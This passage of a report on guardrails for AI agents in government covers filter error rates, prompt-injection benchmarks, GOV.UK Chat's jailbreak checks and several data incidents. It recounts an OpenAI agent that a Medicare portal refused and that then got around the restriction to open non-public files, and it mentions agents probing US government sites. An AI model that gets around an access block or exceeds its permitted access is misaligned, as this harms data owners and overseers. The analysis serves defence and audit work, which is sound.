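|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 8,991 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 8,910 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 8,100 | 51% |

Half of the filter's blocks would be correct only if nearly 1 in 10 calls broke a rule. A service with that many violations would do better to find out why its agents propose such calls than to rely on a filter.

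With the AgentDojo rates instead, the filter would catch 54 of the 100 violations and wrongly block 9,990 legitimate calls. Even with PolyGuard-8B's more balanced error rates on harmful prompts, only about 1 per cent of the blocked calls would be violations. If 1 call in 1,000 is a violation, a filter that catches 85 per cent of violations would have to block fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate calls for half its blocks to be correct. A test with 60 calls is much too small to show that a filter can do this.

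These calculations assume that the test's error rates would also apply in the service. Most real calls are routine, so a filter might wrongly block a far smaller share of them than it did in a test designed to be difficult. But a filter that wrongly blocks a routine call, such as opening a file with the word "overdose" in its title, could block that call every time.

If the filter refers calls to staff instead of blocking them, a legitimate call that it flags could still go ahead after a delay for review. But at two minutes each, the 9,076 reviews would take about 300 hours, or eight weeks of one officer's time. Officers would see about 106 legitimate calls for every violation. The filter would refer 85 of the original 100 violations and miss the other 15. If officers recognised 90 per cent of those 85, they would stop about 77.

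The office could reduce the work by using the filter only on calls where an error would matter. Suppose 15,000 of the 100,000 calls change a record or send something outside the office, and all 100 violations are among them. With the same error rates, the filter would refer 1,426 calls for review. Precision would rise to only 6 per cent, but one officer could review the calls in about 48 hours, little more than a working week.

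### Training a filter on tool calls

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, collected recordings of agents at work and labelled each tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. They then trained a filter called TS-Guard to check calls before they run. It uses the proposed call and the agent's earlier steps to judge whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe.

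The table shows the share of violations that each of three filters caught, followed by the share of safe calls it wrongly flagged. Controversial calls count as violations. The second share is calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

| Recordings | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | TS-Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentHarm (harmful user requests) | 81% / 18% | 96% / 78% | 97% / 46% |
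| ASB (attacks and harmful tools) | 15% / 8% | 60% / 29% | 94% / 4% |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 22% / 4% | 100% / 62% | 89% / 7% |

Llama Guard 3 did well when a user asked for something harmful, but missed most violations in the other two settings. Its 22 per cent on AgentDojo is lower than the 54 per cent in Ray's test, perhaps because it had to judge the agent's steps instead of the attacker's instruction by itself. GPT-4o caught every AgentDojo violation but also flagged most of the safe calls, so an agent behind that filter would get very little done.

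TS-Guard had by far the best balance on ASB and AgentDojo, though the ASB result is less independent because the researchers trained TS-Guard on other parts of the same collection. On AgentHarm, its F1 score was 90 even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe calls, because 72 per cent of the calls in that test were violations.

If 1 call in 1,000 broke a rule, TS-Guard's error rates on AgentDojo would also give a low precision, about 1 per cent. Training on actions helps a filter find more violations, but its false-block rate would still have to be much lower before an office could trust its blocks without review.

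How a system responds when a filter flags a problem also matters. Mou and colleagues compared a system that ended the task with one that sent TS-Guard's explanation back to the agent. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, the share of successful attacks fell from 56 per cent to about 1 per cent with either system. The agent completed 27 per cent of its ordinary tasks with no defence, 21 per cent with the system that ended tasks and 43 per cent with the system that gave feedback. The system that ended tasks also used a second filter on incoming text, so the response to a flag may not account for the whole difference between the two.

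A test on ASB helps to show whether an agent benefits from the explanation or only from the block, which the airline experiments left open. Attacks succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time with no filter, 26 per cent when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7 per cent when it received the full explanation. The agent also completed more ordinary tasks with the explanation. If the benefits office used a filter of this kind, it should therefore send the reason back with the refusal, as long as the reason doesn't contain the medical details the filter was meant to protect.

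### Checking the words or the call

Because an agent often writes some text alongside a tool call, an office might ask whether it needs to inspect the call itself. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios involving finance, health records, email, databases and system administration, each run on four commercial models under four conditions. The researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard.

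| Check | Unsafe tool calls carried out | False positives | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.6% | – | 70.2% |
| Agent's text only | 8.1% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 2.2% | 70.8% |
| Tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 1.7% | 71.3% |

Checking calls in advance cut unsafe actions by about 27 per cent. The company's headline figure is 33 per cent, but that comes from the last condition, in which the agent could also revise its plan. Even then, about two-thirds of the unsafe actions still went through. The difference between checking the text and checking the call could easily be due to chance, so this experiment does not show that checking the call works better.

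The full system's effect also varied widely by kind of work, which the overall figures don't show. It reduced the rate of unsafe calls from 21.5 to 10.5 per cent for file and database operations, which most resemble work on the benefits office's records, and to zero for health records. For system administration, the rate fell only from 21.5 to 16.5 per cent.

The best place for the check also varied with the agent's model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the unsafe rate was 2.4 per cent when the filter checked the text and 6.8 per cent when it checked the call. Verma and colleagues explain that when this model refused in words, it usually didn't make the call either. With the other three models, checking the call gave the lower rate. An office that changes its agent's model should therefore test the filter again.

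## Filters in running government services

A filter's errors are harder to count in public use than in a test, because nobody supplies the correct answers in advance. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot built by the UK's Government Digital Service, is a good example of this problem because its developers have published a good deal about its checks. The service opened quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026. By its official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

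GOV.UK Chat answers from the government's published guidance on subjects such as tax, driving and benefits. It has no access to anyone's records and doesn't make decisions or take actions for its users. Its results are therefore evidence about text filters, but they can't show how well a check would stop an AI agent from opening the wrong file.

### The path of a question

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record that the UK's technology department published in October 2025, describes how ordinary code checks each question for patterns typical of personal data before the system stores the question or sends it to a language model. Text with an @ sign in the middle is probably an email address, and a run of 16 digits is probably a card number. If the code finds either of these, or a phone number, it rejects the question and tells the user.

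Patterns can't identify sensitive information that has no fixed form. *Government launches AI chatbot*, from the consumer group Which?, notes that users can still include details such as their salary. A question that mentions an illness would also get past the pattern check, reach the model and be stored in a database for 12 months. DSIT expects a later check to catch personal data in the answer, but that check runs after the model has processed the question. The model runs in the government's own account with Amazon's cloud service, which limits who can see the data.

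The next check looks for jailbreaking, or manipulating a language model into producing something it shouldn't. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the Government Digital Service's developer documentation, last updated in April 2026, describes this check as another call to a language model, which reads the question and returns a pass or a fail.

The system also has a question router, a model that picks from a fixed set of ways to respond, such as returning a greeting, explaining that the service doesn't give advice, or searching the guidance. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the router helps protect the system from harmful or irrelevant questions. The model makes its choice through a tool call that changes nothing outside the conversation.

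When the router chooses a search, the system looks through about 100,000 pages of guidance and gives the relevant extracts to the model, which drafts an answer. Another model call then compares the draft with a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. If the draft breaks the third and fourth rules, for example, the check returns "True" with the numbers 3 and 4, and the user doesn't see the draft.

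The developers keep the rules in a private repository. This makes it harder for an attacker to write a question that avoids them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the rules are sensible.

### Why one check covers all the rules

The check on answers dates from a decision of 9 July 2024, which Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records. Testers had attacked the chatbot and obtained problematic answers that the developers didn't believe they could prevent by rewording its prompt. The developers considered three designs:

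| Design | Expected advantages | Expected drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, more expensive and more likely to hit the supplier's usage limits |
| One model call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the long prompt might fail |
| A model trained for the task | Accurate and tailored to the service | Needs a large training set, retraining and extra spending on each use |

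They chose to check all the rules in a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o because this had been accurate enough in their tests and a deadline for the first live pilot was approaching. The published record contains no accuracy figures.

It lists several risks that the developers accepted. They still had to assess the check's accuracy, and unless they trained their own model, they would have no evidence on whether one would do better. They had not worked out how the rules' order and relative importance would affect the result. They planned to watch for false blocks, which would make the chatbot less useful. They considered misses acceptable because the pilot was closed to the general public.

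That last reason no longer applies, since anyone with the app can now use the service. Anthropic's Claude models have also replaced GPT-4o, but one check still covers a whole set of rules. Adding a ninth rule could therefore affect how the model applies the third, so the developers need to retest all the rules after any change to the prompt or the model. Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes their program for this, which runs a component of the chatbot on prepared inputs and compares its output with the expected results. Since the pilots, the developers have also described automated monitoring that flags possible problems in live conversations for people to review.

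### Two pilots and 508 attempts

The fullest results come from two public pilots described in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks.

The share of answers judged accurate rose from 76 per cent at the earliest measurement to 90 per cent at the latest. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The developers credit the improvement to their own data scientists and to better language models, so the increase doesn't measure what the filters contributed.

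The developers counted 508 jailbreak attempts across both pilots, about 2 per cent of all questions, and reported that the checks had prevented every one. A government minister told Parliament the same about the October 2025 pilot (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The developers don't explain how they found the 508 jailbreak attempts, so it is unclear what the result proves. If they counted the questions that the jailbreak check rejected, the success rate would be 100 per cent by definition. For example, if users had made 5,080 attempts and the check had recognised only one in ten, the developers would still have counted 508 attempts and found that the check stopped all of them. Some of the other attempts would probably have failed anyway, because the main model refused or the check on answers caught the result, but nobody would know how many. Innocent questions that the check wrongly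 rejected would also have been counted as prevented attacks.

The count would be stronger evidence if it came from people reading the conversations. Reviewers scored 1,084 questions and answers from the first pilot, but the developers don't say whether the reviewers were looking for attacks. Even if they had picked these at random and found no successful attacks, the pilot's 23,838 questions could still have included up to about 66, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

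If the 508 attempts were instead all the attempts made, and each was independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. That figure would apply only to people like those who took part. A curious volunteer who types one rude request is much easier to stop than an attacker who studies each refusal and tries again.

The developers acknowledge that the checks are imperfect. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), published as the first pilot began, reported that jailbreaking had worked in internal testing and remained possible. Later tests, including some with the UK's AI Security Institute, found the chatbot resilient overall, but the testers warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreaking attempt would fail.

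A successful attack on GOV.UK Chat would also do limited harm. The attacker would usually get an offensive or embarrassing answer on their own phone. A miss rate that is tolerable here might be far too high for an agent that can change bank accounts.

### Legitimate questions that the checks stopped

The developers identified false blocks as a concern in 2024, but their account of the pilots gives no false-block rate. Users asked 26,000 questions, not counting the 508 attempted attacks. If the checks wrongly blocked 1 per cent of these questions, 260 went unanswered. At 2 per cent, it would be 520, more than the number of attempted attacks.

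GOV.UK Chat's answer rate is the nearest published figure to a rate of wrongly blocked questions. The chatbot now answers 88 per cent of questions within its scope. If wrongly blocked questions count as unanswered, they make up at most the other 12 per cent. Most of that 12 per cent may be unrelated to the filters, since the chatbot also fails to answer when a question is unclear or it can't find the right guidance. During the first pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased a question, so the developers let the chatbot ask for clarification.

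Staff could measure how often the model-based checks wrongly block questions by reading a random sample of the blocked ones, which the 12-month database should make possible. This would be harder for the pattern check, because the system stores a question only after it passes that check. For example, the check might block someone who pastes in a phone number and asks whether it belongs to the tax office, and staff would have no copy of the question to review. The developers could still test the check on invented questions of this kind.

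### Misleading answers that pass

An answer can be wrong without containing anything offensive, personal or illegal. After the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked GOV.UK Chat whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot told him the scheme had no upper income limit, but parents can lose the benefit at a threshold of £100,000.

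Nothing in that answer would trigger a check for tone or political rhetoric. To find the mistake, a filter would have to compare the answer with the right page of the guidance. If the chatbot's search had missed the page with the threshold, a filter given only the same extracts could rate the answer as well supported. Neidle's examples show that such errors reach users, but he chose the questions himself, so the examples can't show how common the errors are.

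Neidle's exchange also shows how hard it is to enforce a ban on advice. The government says GOV.UK Chat provides information, while Neidle says it "gives the impression it provides advice". A general statement about who qualifies for childcare support is clearly information. But when a user gives a salary and asks what will happen to their own entitlement, the chatbot has to apply the rules to that person's circumstances. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the reply is advice, yet a filter has to decide every time.

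### Showing an answer while the model writes it

In the pilots, GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. The checks account for some of that time, since the model has to finish its draft and the draft has to be checked before the user sees any of it. The developers asked 144 people to try answers at different speeds, and satisfaction rose when the answers seemed to arrive faster.

The developers are considering streaming as one remedy. It shows the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest. People liked it in testing, but the developers say it would mean redesigning some of the checks and would take substantial work.

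The current check needs a complete answer, but with streaming, the user has already read most of the answer by the time it is complete. Running the check at the end and removing a bad answer from the screen can't undo what the user has already learned or believed. Checking each sentence before it appears would require more model calls, and the meaning of one sentence may still depend on the next. For example, "You don't need to report this income" could be correct if the following sentence limits it to people who earn less than a certain amount, but seriously misleading without that limit.

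A compromise would be to hold back one paragraph at a time and check it along with everything before it. Users would wait less than they do now to see the first text, but the check could still miss a problem that becomes clear only in a later paragraph.

Tool calls don't raise this problem in the same way. A gate can wait for a complete request to change a bank account, because an incomplete request has no effect. The hypothetical benefits office could also wait for a complete letter to a claimant, since she doesn't see the letter while the agent is writing it.

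### Singapore's shared checks

The Government Digital Service built its checks for one chatbot, while Singapore's GovTech offers checks to many agencies through AI Guardian, the platform that also runs its LionGuard 2 filter. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes the platform's two main tools. Agencies use Litmus to test an AI application before launch and Sentinel to supply guardrails while it runs.

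Sentinel offers a library of guardrails, some from outside suppliers and some that GovTech made. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*, agencies can apply them to a model's inputs and outputs to reduce problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and abusive language. Sentinel is a multi-tenant service, meaning several agencies use the same installation.

Using Sentinel saves a small agency the work of choosing a filter, running it and keeping up with new attacks. GovTech can improve a guardrail once for all agencies, but a bad update could start blocking legitimate work in several of them on the same day. Each agency would also have to decide whether its application fails open or closed if Sentinel goes down.

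Each agency would still have to test Sentinel on its own material, since a filter that works well on questions about parking permits could block much of a health service's ordinary work. Litmus may help with this testing.

GovTech doesn't give miss rates or false-block rates for Sentinel. The published scores for LionGuard 2 come from test sets and cover only one of the filters an agency might choose.

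### From answers to actions

The UK Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes early work on letting users complete simple transactions within a chatbot conversation, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI. In January 2026, the government announced that Anthropic would help it build an assistant for job seekers. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* presents the assistant as part of a plan to use AI agents in national services, with a pilot expected later that year. GOV.UK Chat was still answering only from published guidance in August, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

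Some of its checks would have to change before it could carry out transactions. The pattern check rejects questions that contain a phone number or an email address, but an agent can't update somebody's phone number without receiving the new one. The developers would have to let personal data in and control which records the agent could reach, and the system would have to confirm that the user had the right to change each record.

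The planned assistant would also remember earlier conversations, so that people looking for work over several months wouldn't have to start again each time. Anthropic says that users will control what it remembers and can opt out. But memory can also preserve a mistake or a planted instruction. A check that examines each message separately might pass a harmless-looking sentence in March and not examine it again when the assistant acts on it in June.

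The United States may face similar choices. It launched an official chatbot on America.gov in September 2026, and the administration wants the site to become the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*).

The figures from GOV.UK Chat would be of little use in planning any such agent. They don't include a miss rate or a false-block rate even for text, and the service has had no actions to check. A pilot that lets an agent change records could fill part of this gap if reviewers checked a random sample of both allowed and blocked changes, and the developers published how many were wrongly allowed and how many were wrongly blocked.

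## Incidents and audits involving government data

GOV.UK Chat has no access to anyone's records, so it could fail only by giving bad answers. Incidents elsewhere have involved files and emails that a government meant to keep private. The most serious incident occurred in Australia in June 2026, when an AI agent from outside the government opened non-public files on a health portal.

### The Medicare portal

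OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am, one of its internal agents tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. The agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, which runs the scheme. This timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal blocked the agent at first, but the agent got around the restriction and opened both public and non-public files.

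The harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics, not patients' records. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, took credentials, deleted data or kept its access. However, OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, and Services Australia had not noticed the breach when it happened. The agency began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate.

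Several checks could have stopped or revealed the breach:

| Check | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls at the statistics institute | The institute | The agent got no non-public data |
| Access restriction on the Medicare portal | Services Australia | It refused the agent once, and the agent then got around it |
| Monitoring of government systems | Australian government | It did not detect the breach |
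| Safeguards on the agent | OpenAI | The internal agent ran without those typical of public models |
| Later review of agent runs | OpenAI | It had found the breach by 12 August |
| Inbox for security reports from the public | Services Australia | Staff began work on OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived |

The same agent failed at the institute but succeeded at another government body that night. The institute may have had better protection, or the agent may have stopped trying sooner there. BOL News also reports that the agent contacted three other government websites, which officials described as authorised access to public information.

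### Ninety-two days

The prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate cyber security learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had apparently not recorded it for the first 54 days. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, nine days before the news reached the office and officials.

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what Information Age called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A review that large is slow even with a very good filter. If a filter checked two billion runs and wrongly flagged one in a million, staff would have to work through 2,000 false alarms to find the real breach. A check on the agent's actions while it ran could have stopped it before it opened the non-public files.

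The 29-day delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already had the incident on record. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told.

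The government also lost time. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia has analysts on duty around the clock, but they did not see the message when it came in. The cyber security team found it in a "daily sweep" the following afternoon, began to validate the report after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, has said that the time between someone finding a weakness and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, a report can go unread for too long in an inbox that staff check once a day. The agency could forward every message sent to that address straight to the duty analysts, though this would sometimes wake them for worthless tip-offs.

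### What the agency's own checks could have done

The gates described earlier sit between an agent and the tools an office gives it. Services Australia did not run this agent, so it could see only the requests arriving at a public website, not the agent's prompt, plan or tool calls. It also could not count on an outside agent to present a credential stating the agent's identity and permissions.

The most reliable protection would have been to keep non-public files off a public-facing server. An agent that gets past the restriction on such a server then finds only public files. For the same reason, an office withholds write access from an agent that only needs to read.

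If the files have to stay, the agency depends on well-maintained software. In May 2026, a few weeks before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies to fix security basics they had long neglected, because AI was cutting the time attacks take from days to hours. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department recommended the Essential Eight, a standard set of defences from the Australian Signals Directorate, and said agencies did not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the government said after the breach that it would retire vulnerable systems faster.

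Faster repairs mean more service interruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept that public-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable while staff fix a weakness, and that some fixes will go wrong. In October, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after security researchers abroad used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. The closures were inconvenient for the public but preferable to leaving the sites open to attack.

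Monitoring could at least have shortened the delay, and the agency already had some. Australia's national auditor, ANAO, examined Services Australia and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC in 2024. FST's *National audit exposes cyber security failings among Govt entities* reports that both had software that collects security alerts and a formal way to rank them, but both fell short in documenting their assessments of threats and weaknesses. An alert system can only use the records it receives and the rules written for it, and an agency that has not listed a portal's weaknesses is less likely to have written rules for them.

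One useful rule would raise an alert when a visitor is refused access and soon afterwards opens a non-public file. Refusals alone would be a poor signal because a public portal turns away many harmless visitors, but the combination should be far rarer. An agency could also plant a decoy file that no legitimate visitor has reason to open, so that almost every alert from it would be worth investigating.

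### The review, the hearing and the new rules

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, covered reporting duties, information sharing within government, the adequacy of the law, and ways to strengthen agencies' own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and others helped carry out the review. Services Australia's staff knew the portal best, but the agency was also helping to judge its own failure.

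OpenAI apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about a breach by their agents, and that both would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, asked about law enforcement, and the Australian Federal Police later answered that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that it saw no need for further action at that stage.

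The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Marles as saying the report showed that the government had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot test that claim without the findings, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government learned about the breach from the company responsible.

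Albanese presented the reporting duty as mandatory, but Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as advising the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. The government also plans a regulator that can fine AI companies and independent tests of their models, and it may make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, but it is still unclear how long they will have to report.

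A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email to Services Australia, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach. It also would not have made the agency read the email sooner, though according to HeadTopics, the government also plans to change how agencies report on their own cyber security.

### Probes of US government websites

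Agents from OpenAI also probed US government websites during the summer of 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing this. Probing a system means testing what it will allow, and does not by itself mean that a check failed.

Like Services Australia, the American agencies had no control over the agents and could defend only their own servers. For them, the important question is whether the probes appeared in their logs before OpenAI disclosed them. Government websites receive automated traffic constantly, and an AI agent's request may look much like a search engine's. An agency that records only successful requests would have no record of failed probes to review after the disclosure.

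### An alert at the US cyber agency

Automated checks can detect much more when they monitor an office's own staff and software. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US federal networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". The uploads triggered automated security warnings meant to catch government material leaving the network.

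The agency's parent department blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees, but the acting director had obtained an exception. A second check, on data leaving the network, identified the documents and recorded the event but did not stop them from reaching ChatGPT. People had to deal with the consequences, which included an internal review of possible harm.

A person, not an agent, made these uploads, but an alert like this would not be enough for rule 3 in the benefits office either. To keep medical details from reaching the translation company, the check has to hold the letter until it has a result.

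Exceptions to a policy deserve as much attention as the alerts it triggers. An office can allow someone to use a restricted website while still blocking them from sending it certain kinds of documents. Senior staff are the most likely to get exceptions, and they often have access to the most sensitive files.

### Copilot and emails labelled confidential

In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed a fault in Copilot Chat, the AI assistant in its office software. The assistant had summarised emails labelled confidential in users' own drafts and sent folders, although their organisations had set rules to stop it from processing them. Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already allowed to see.

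The rule was simple enough for ordinary code to apply by checking each email's label, but the code did not apply it properly in those folders. Nobody had to reword a request to get around the rule, and a fault like this can let through every labelled email in the affected folders until someone repairs it.

A tester could also have found the fault easily by putting one labelled email in each folder, asking the assistant to summarise each one and checking that it refused. An office that buys its checks from a supplier can run this test after each update without seeing the supplier's code.

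The BBC reported that a notice about the fault appeared on a support dashboard for health service staff in England, and the health service said that no patient information had been exposed. The notice shows that a public body used the affected product, but not that the fault harmed it. Copilot is the main approved AI tool in UK central government, according to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), so one supplier's mistake could weaken the same check in many departments at once.

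### What auditors have examined

The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises UK public spending for Parliament, wrote that guide in May 2026 for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The guide defines guardrails broadly, as the rules, controls and safeguards that keep AI use safe and ethical. Its examples include written rules on how staff may use AI, measures to protect data, tests for bias, people who oversee automated decisions, and clear responsibility for the results. Only some of these could stop an agent while it runs, since a written policy on acceptable use, for example, can't block a tool call.

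The NAO's suggested questions for the committees include whether measures exist to prevent harmful outputs and keep systems safe over time, and whether senior leaders actively assure themselves that the organisation is meeting its data protection and legal duties in practice. The second question is more demanding because a committee could follow up by asking for evidence. The benefits office could truthfully answer "yes" to the first even if its filter missed half of all violations.

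Elsewhere in the guide, the NAO asks whether it is clear how a pilot's success criteria are "scored and measured", and it warns of pilots that drift into live use without proper controls. For larger projects, it asks for robust testing and the resources to carry it out. A committee applying this to a guardrail could ask how many known violations the testers tried, how many got through, and how many legitimate actions the guardrail stopped. The guide does not include those questions or a measured error rate for any guardrail.

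The National Audit Office lists eight types of AI in government, from fraud detection to coding assistants, and none is an agent that changes official records. The closest types are tools that copy details from an application form into a case management system and tools that sort incoming correspondence. Both use personal data, and an error in either could put false information on someone's file.

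The NAO paid more attention to the risks from AI used by people outside government. It warned that automated tools could flood public bodies with submissions, make fraud harder to detect, and lower the cost of cyber attacks and attempts to extract sensitive data. It told committees to ensure their organisations could anticipate, monitor and mitigate these risks. The agent opened the files in Australia the following month, but nobody had intended an attack.

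ANAO's 2024 audit found that Services Australia had only partly implemented effective arrangements for responding to and recovering from cyber security incidents, a control that would matter in the Medicare case. The agency agreed to all 10 recommendations addressed to it. The finding does not measure what share of intrusions the agency would detect, and the agency may have improved in the two years between the audit and the breach.

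Some of the figures that auditors publish are self-reported by the bodies under audit. ANAO reports that 71 per cent of a large group of federal bodies rated themselves at the second maturity level for regular backups. If an office's agent has overwritten a record, a high rating is reassuring only if the backups work. An auditor can check this by asking the office to restore a random sample of records.

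ANAO has also audited an AI model that the federal health department used between July 2024 and December 2025 to detect possible fraud by doctors and other health providers. Like a filter, the model flags some claims and passes others, so an auditor could count its errors in the same way, by investigating a random sample of both. The result would show how well the model finds suspicious claims for payment, but not how well a guardrail stops an agent from opening the wrong file.

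### Why incidents give no failure rate

To calculate a check's miss rate, an office needs to know how many violations the check faced and how many it let through. Case reports supply, at best, part of the second number. Government monitoring missed the only breach of the Medicare portal that OpenAI reported. A monitor that never detects anything would have missed it, but so could one that detects 19 breaches in 20.

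Publicly known incidents are not a fair sample either, because somebody has to notice an incident and then disclose it. The Medicare breach became known because OpenAI kept records of its agents' runs, searched them and sent an email. A less careful developer, or a criminal, would have done none of this, and the portal might still have no known incidents.

Better detection can make a government look less secure. Australian government bodies accounted for 31 per cent of the cyber security incidents reported to the Australian Signals Directorate in 2022–23, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). They may have had more incidents than other organisations or been more willing to report them. If Australia makes AI companies report breaches, the number of reported breaches will probably rise in the first year even if the agents behave no worse.

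An agency can better estimate its incident rate by comparing two separate lists of incidents. Suppose its own monitoring found 40 in a year, an outside review found 30, and 12 were on both lists. The monitoring caught 12 of the 30 that the reviewers found, or 40 per cent. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and about 42 were on neither list. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both would tend to include the obvious incidents, so the true total would probably be higher than 100.

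This record includes almost no false blocks. A newspaper will report that an agent opened secret files, but not that a check stopped an officer from opening a file she needed, and the officer may just find another way to do the job. An office that learned only from incidents would keep tightening its checks after each one without knowing how much legitimate work they stop.
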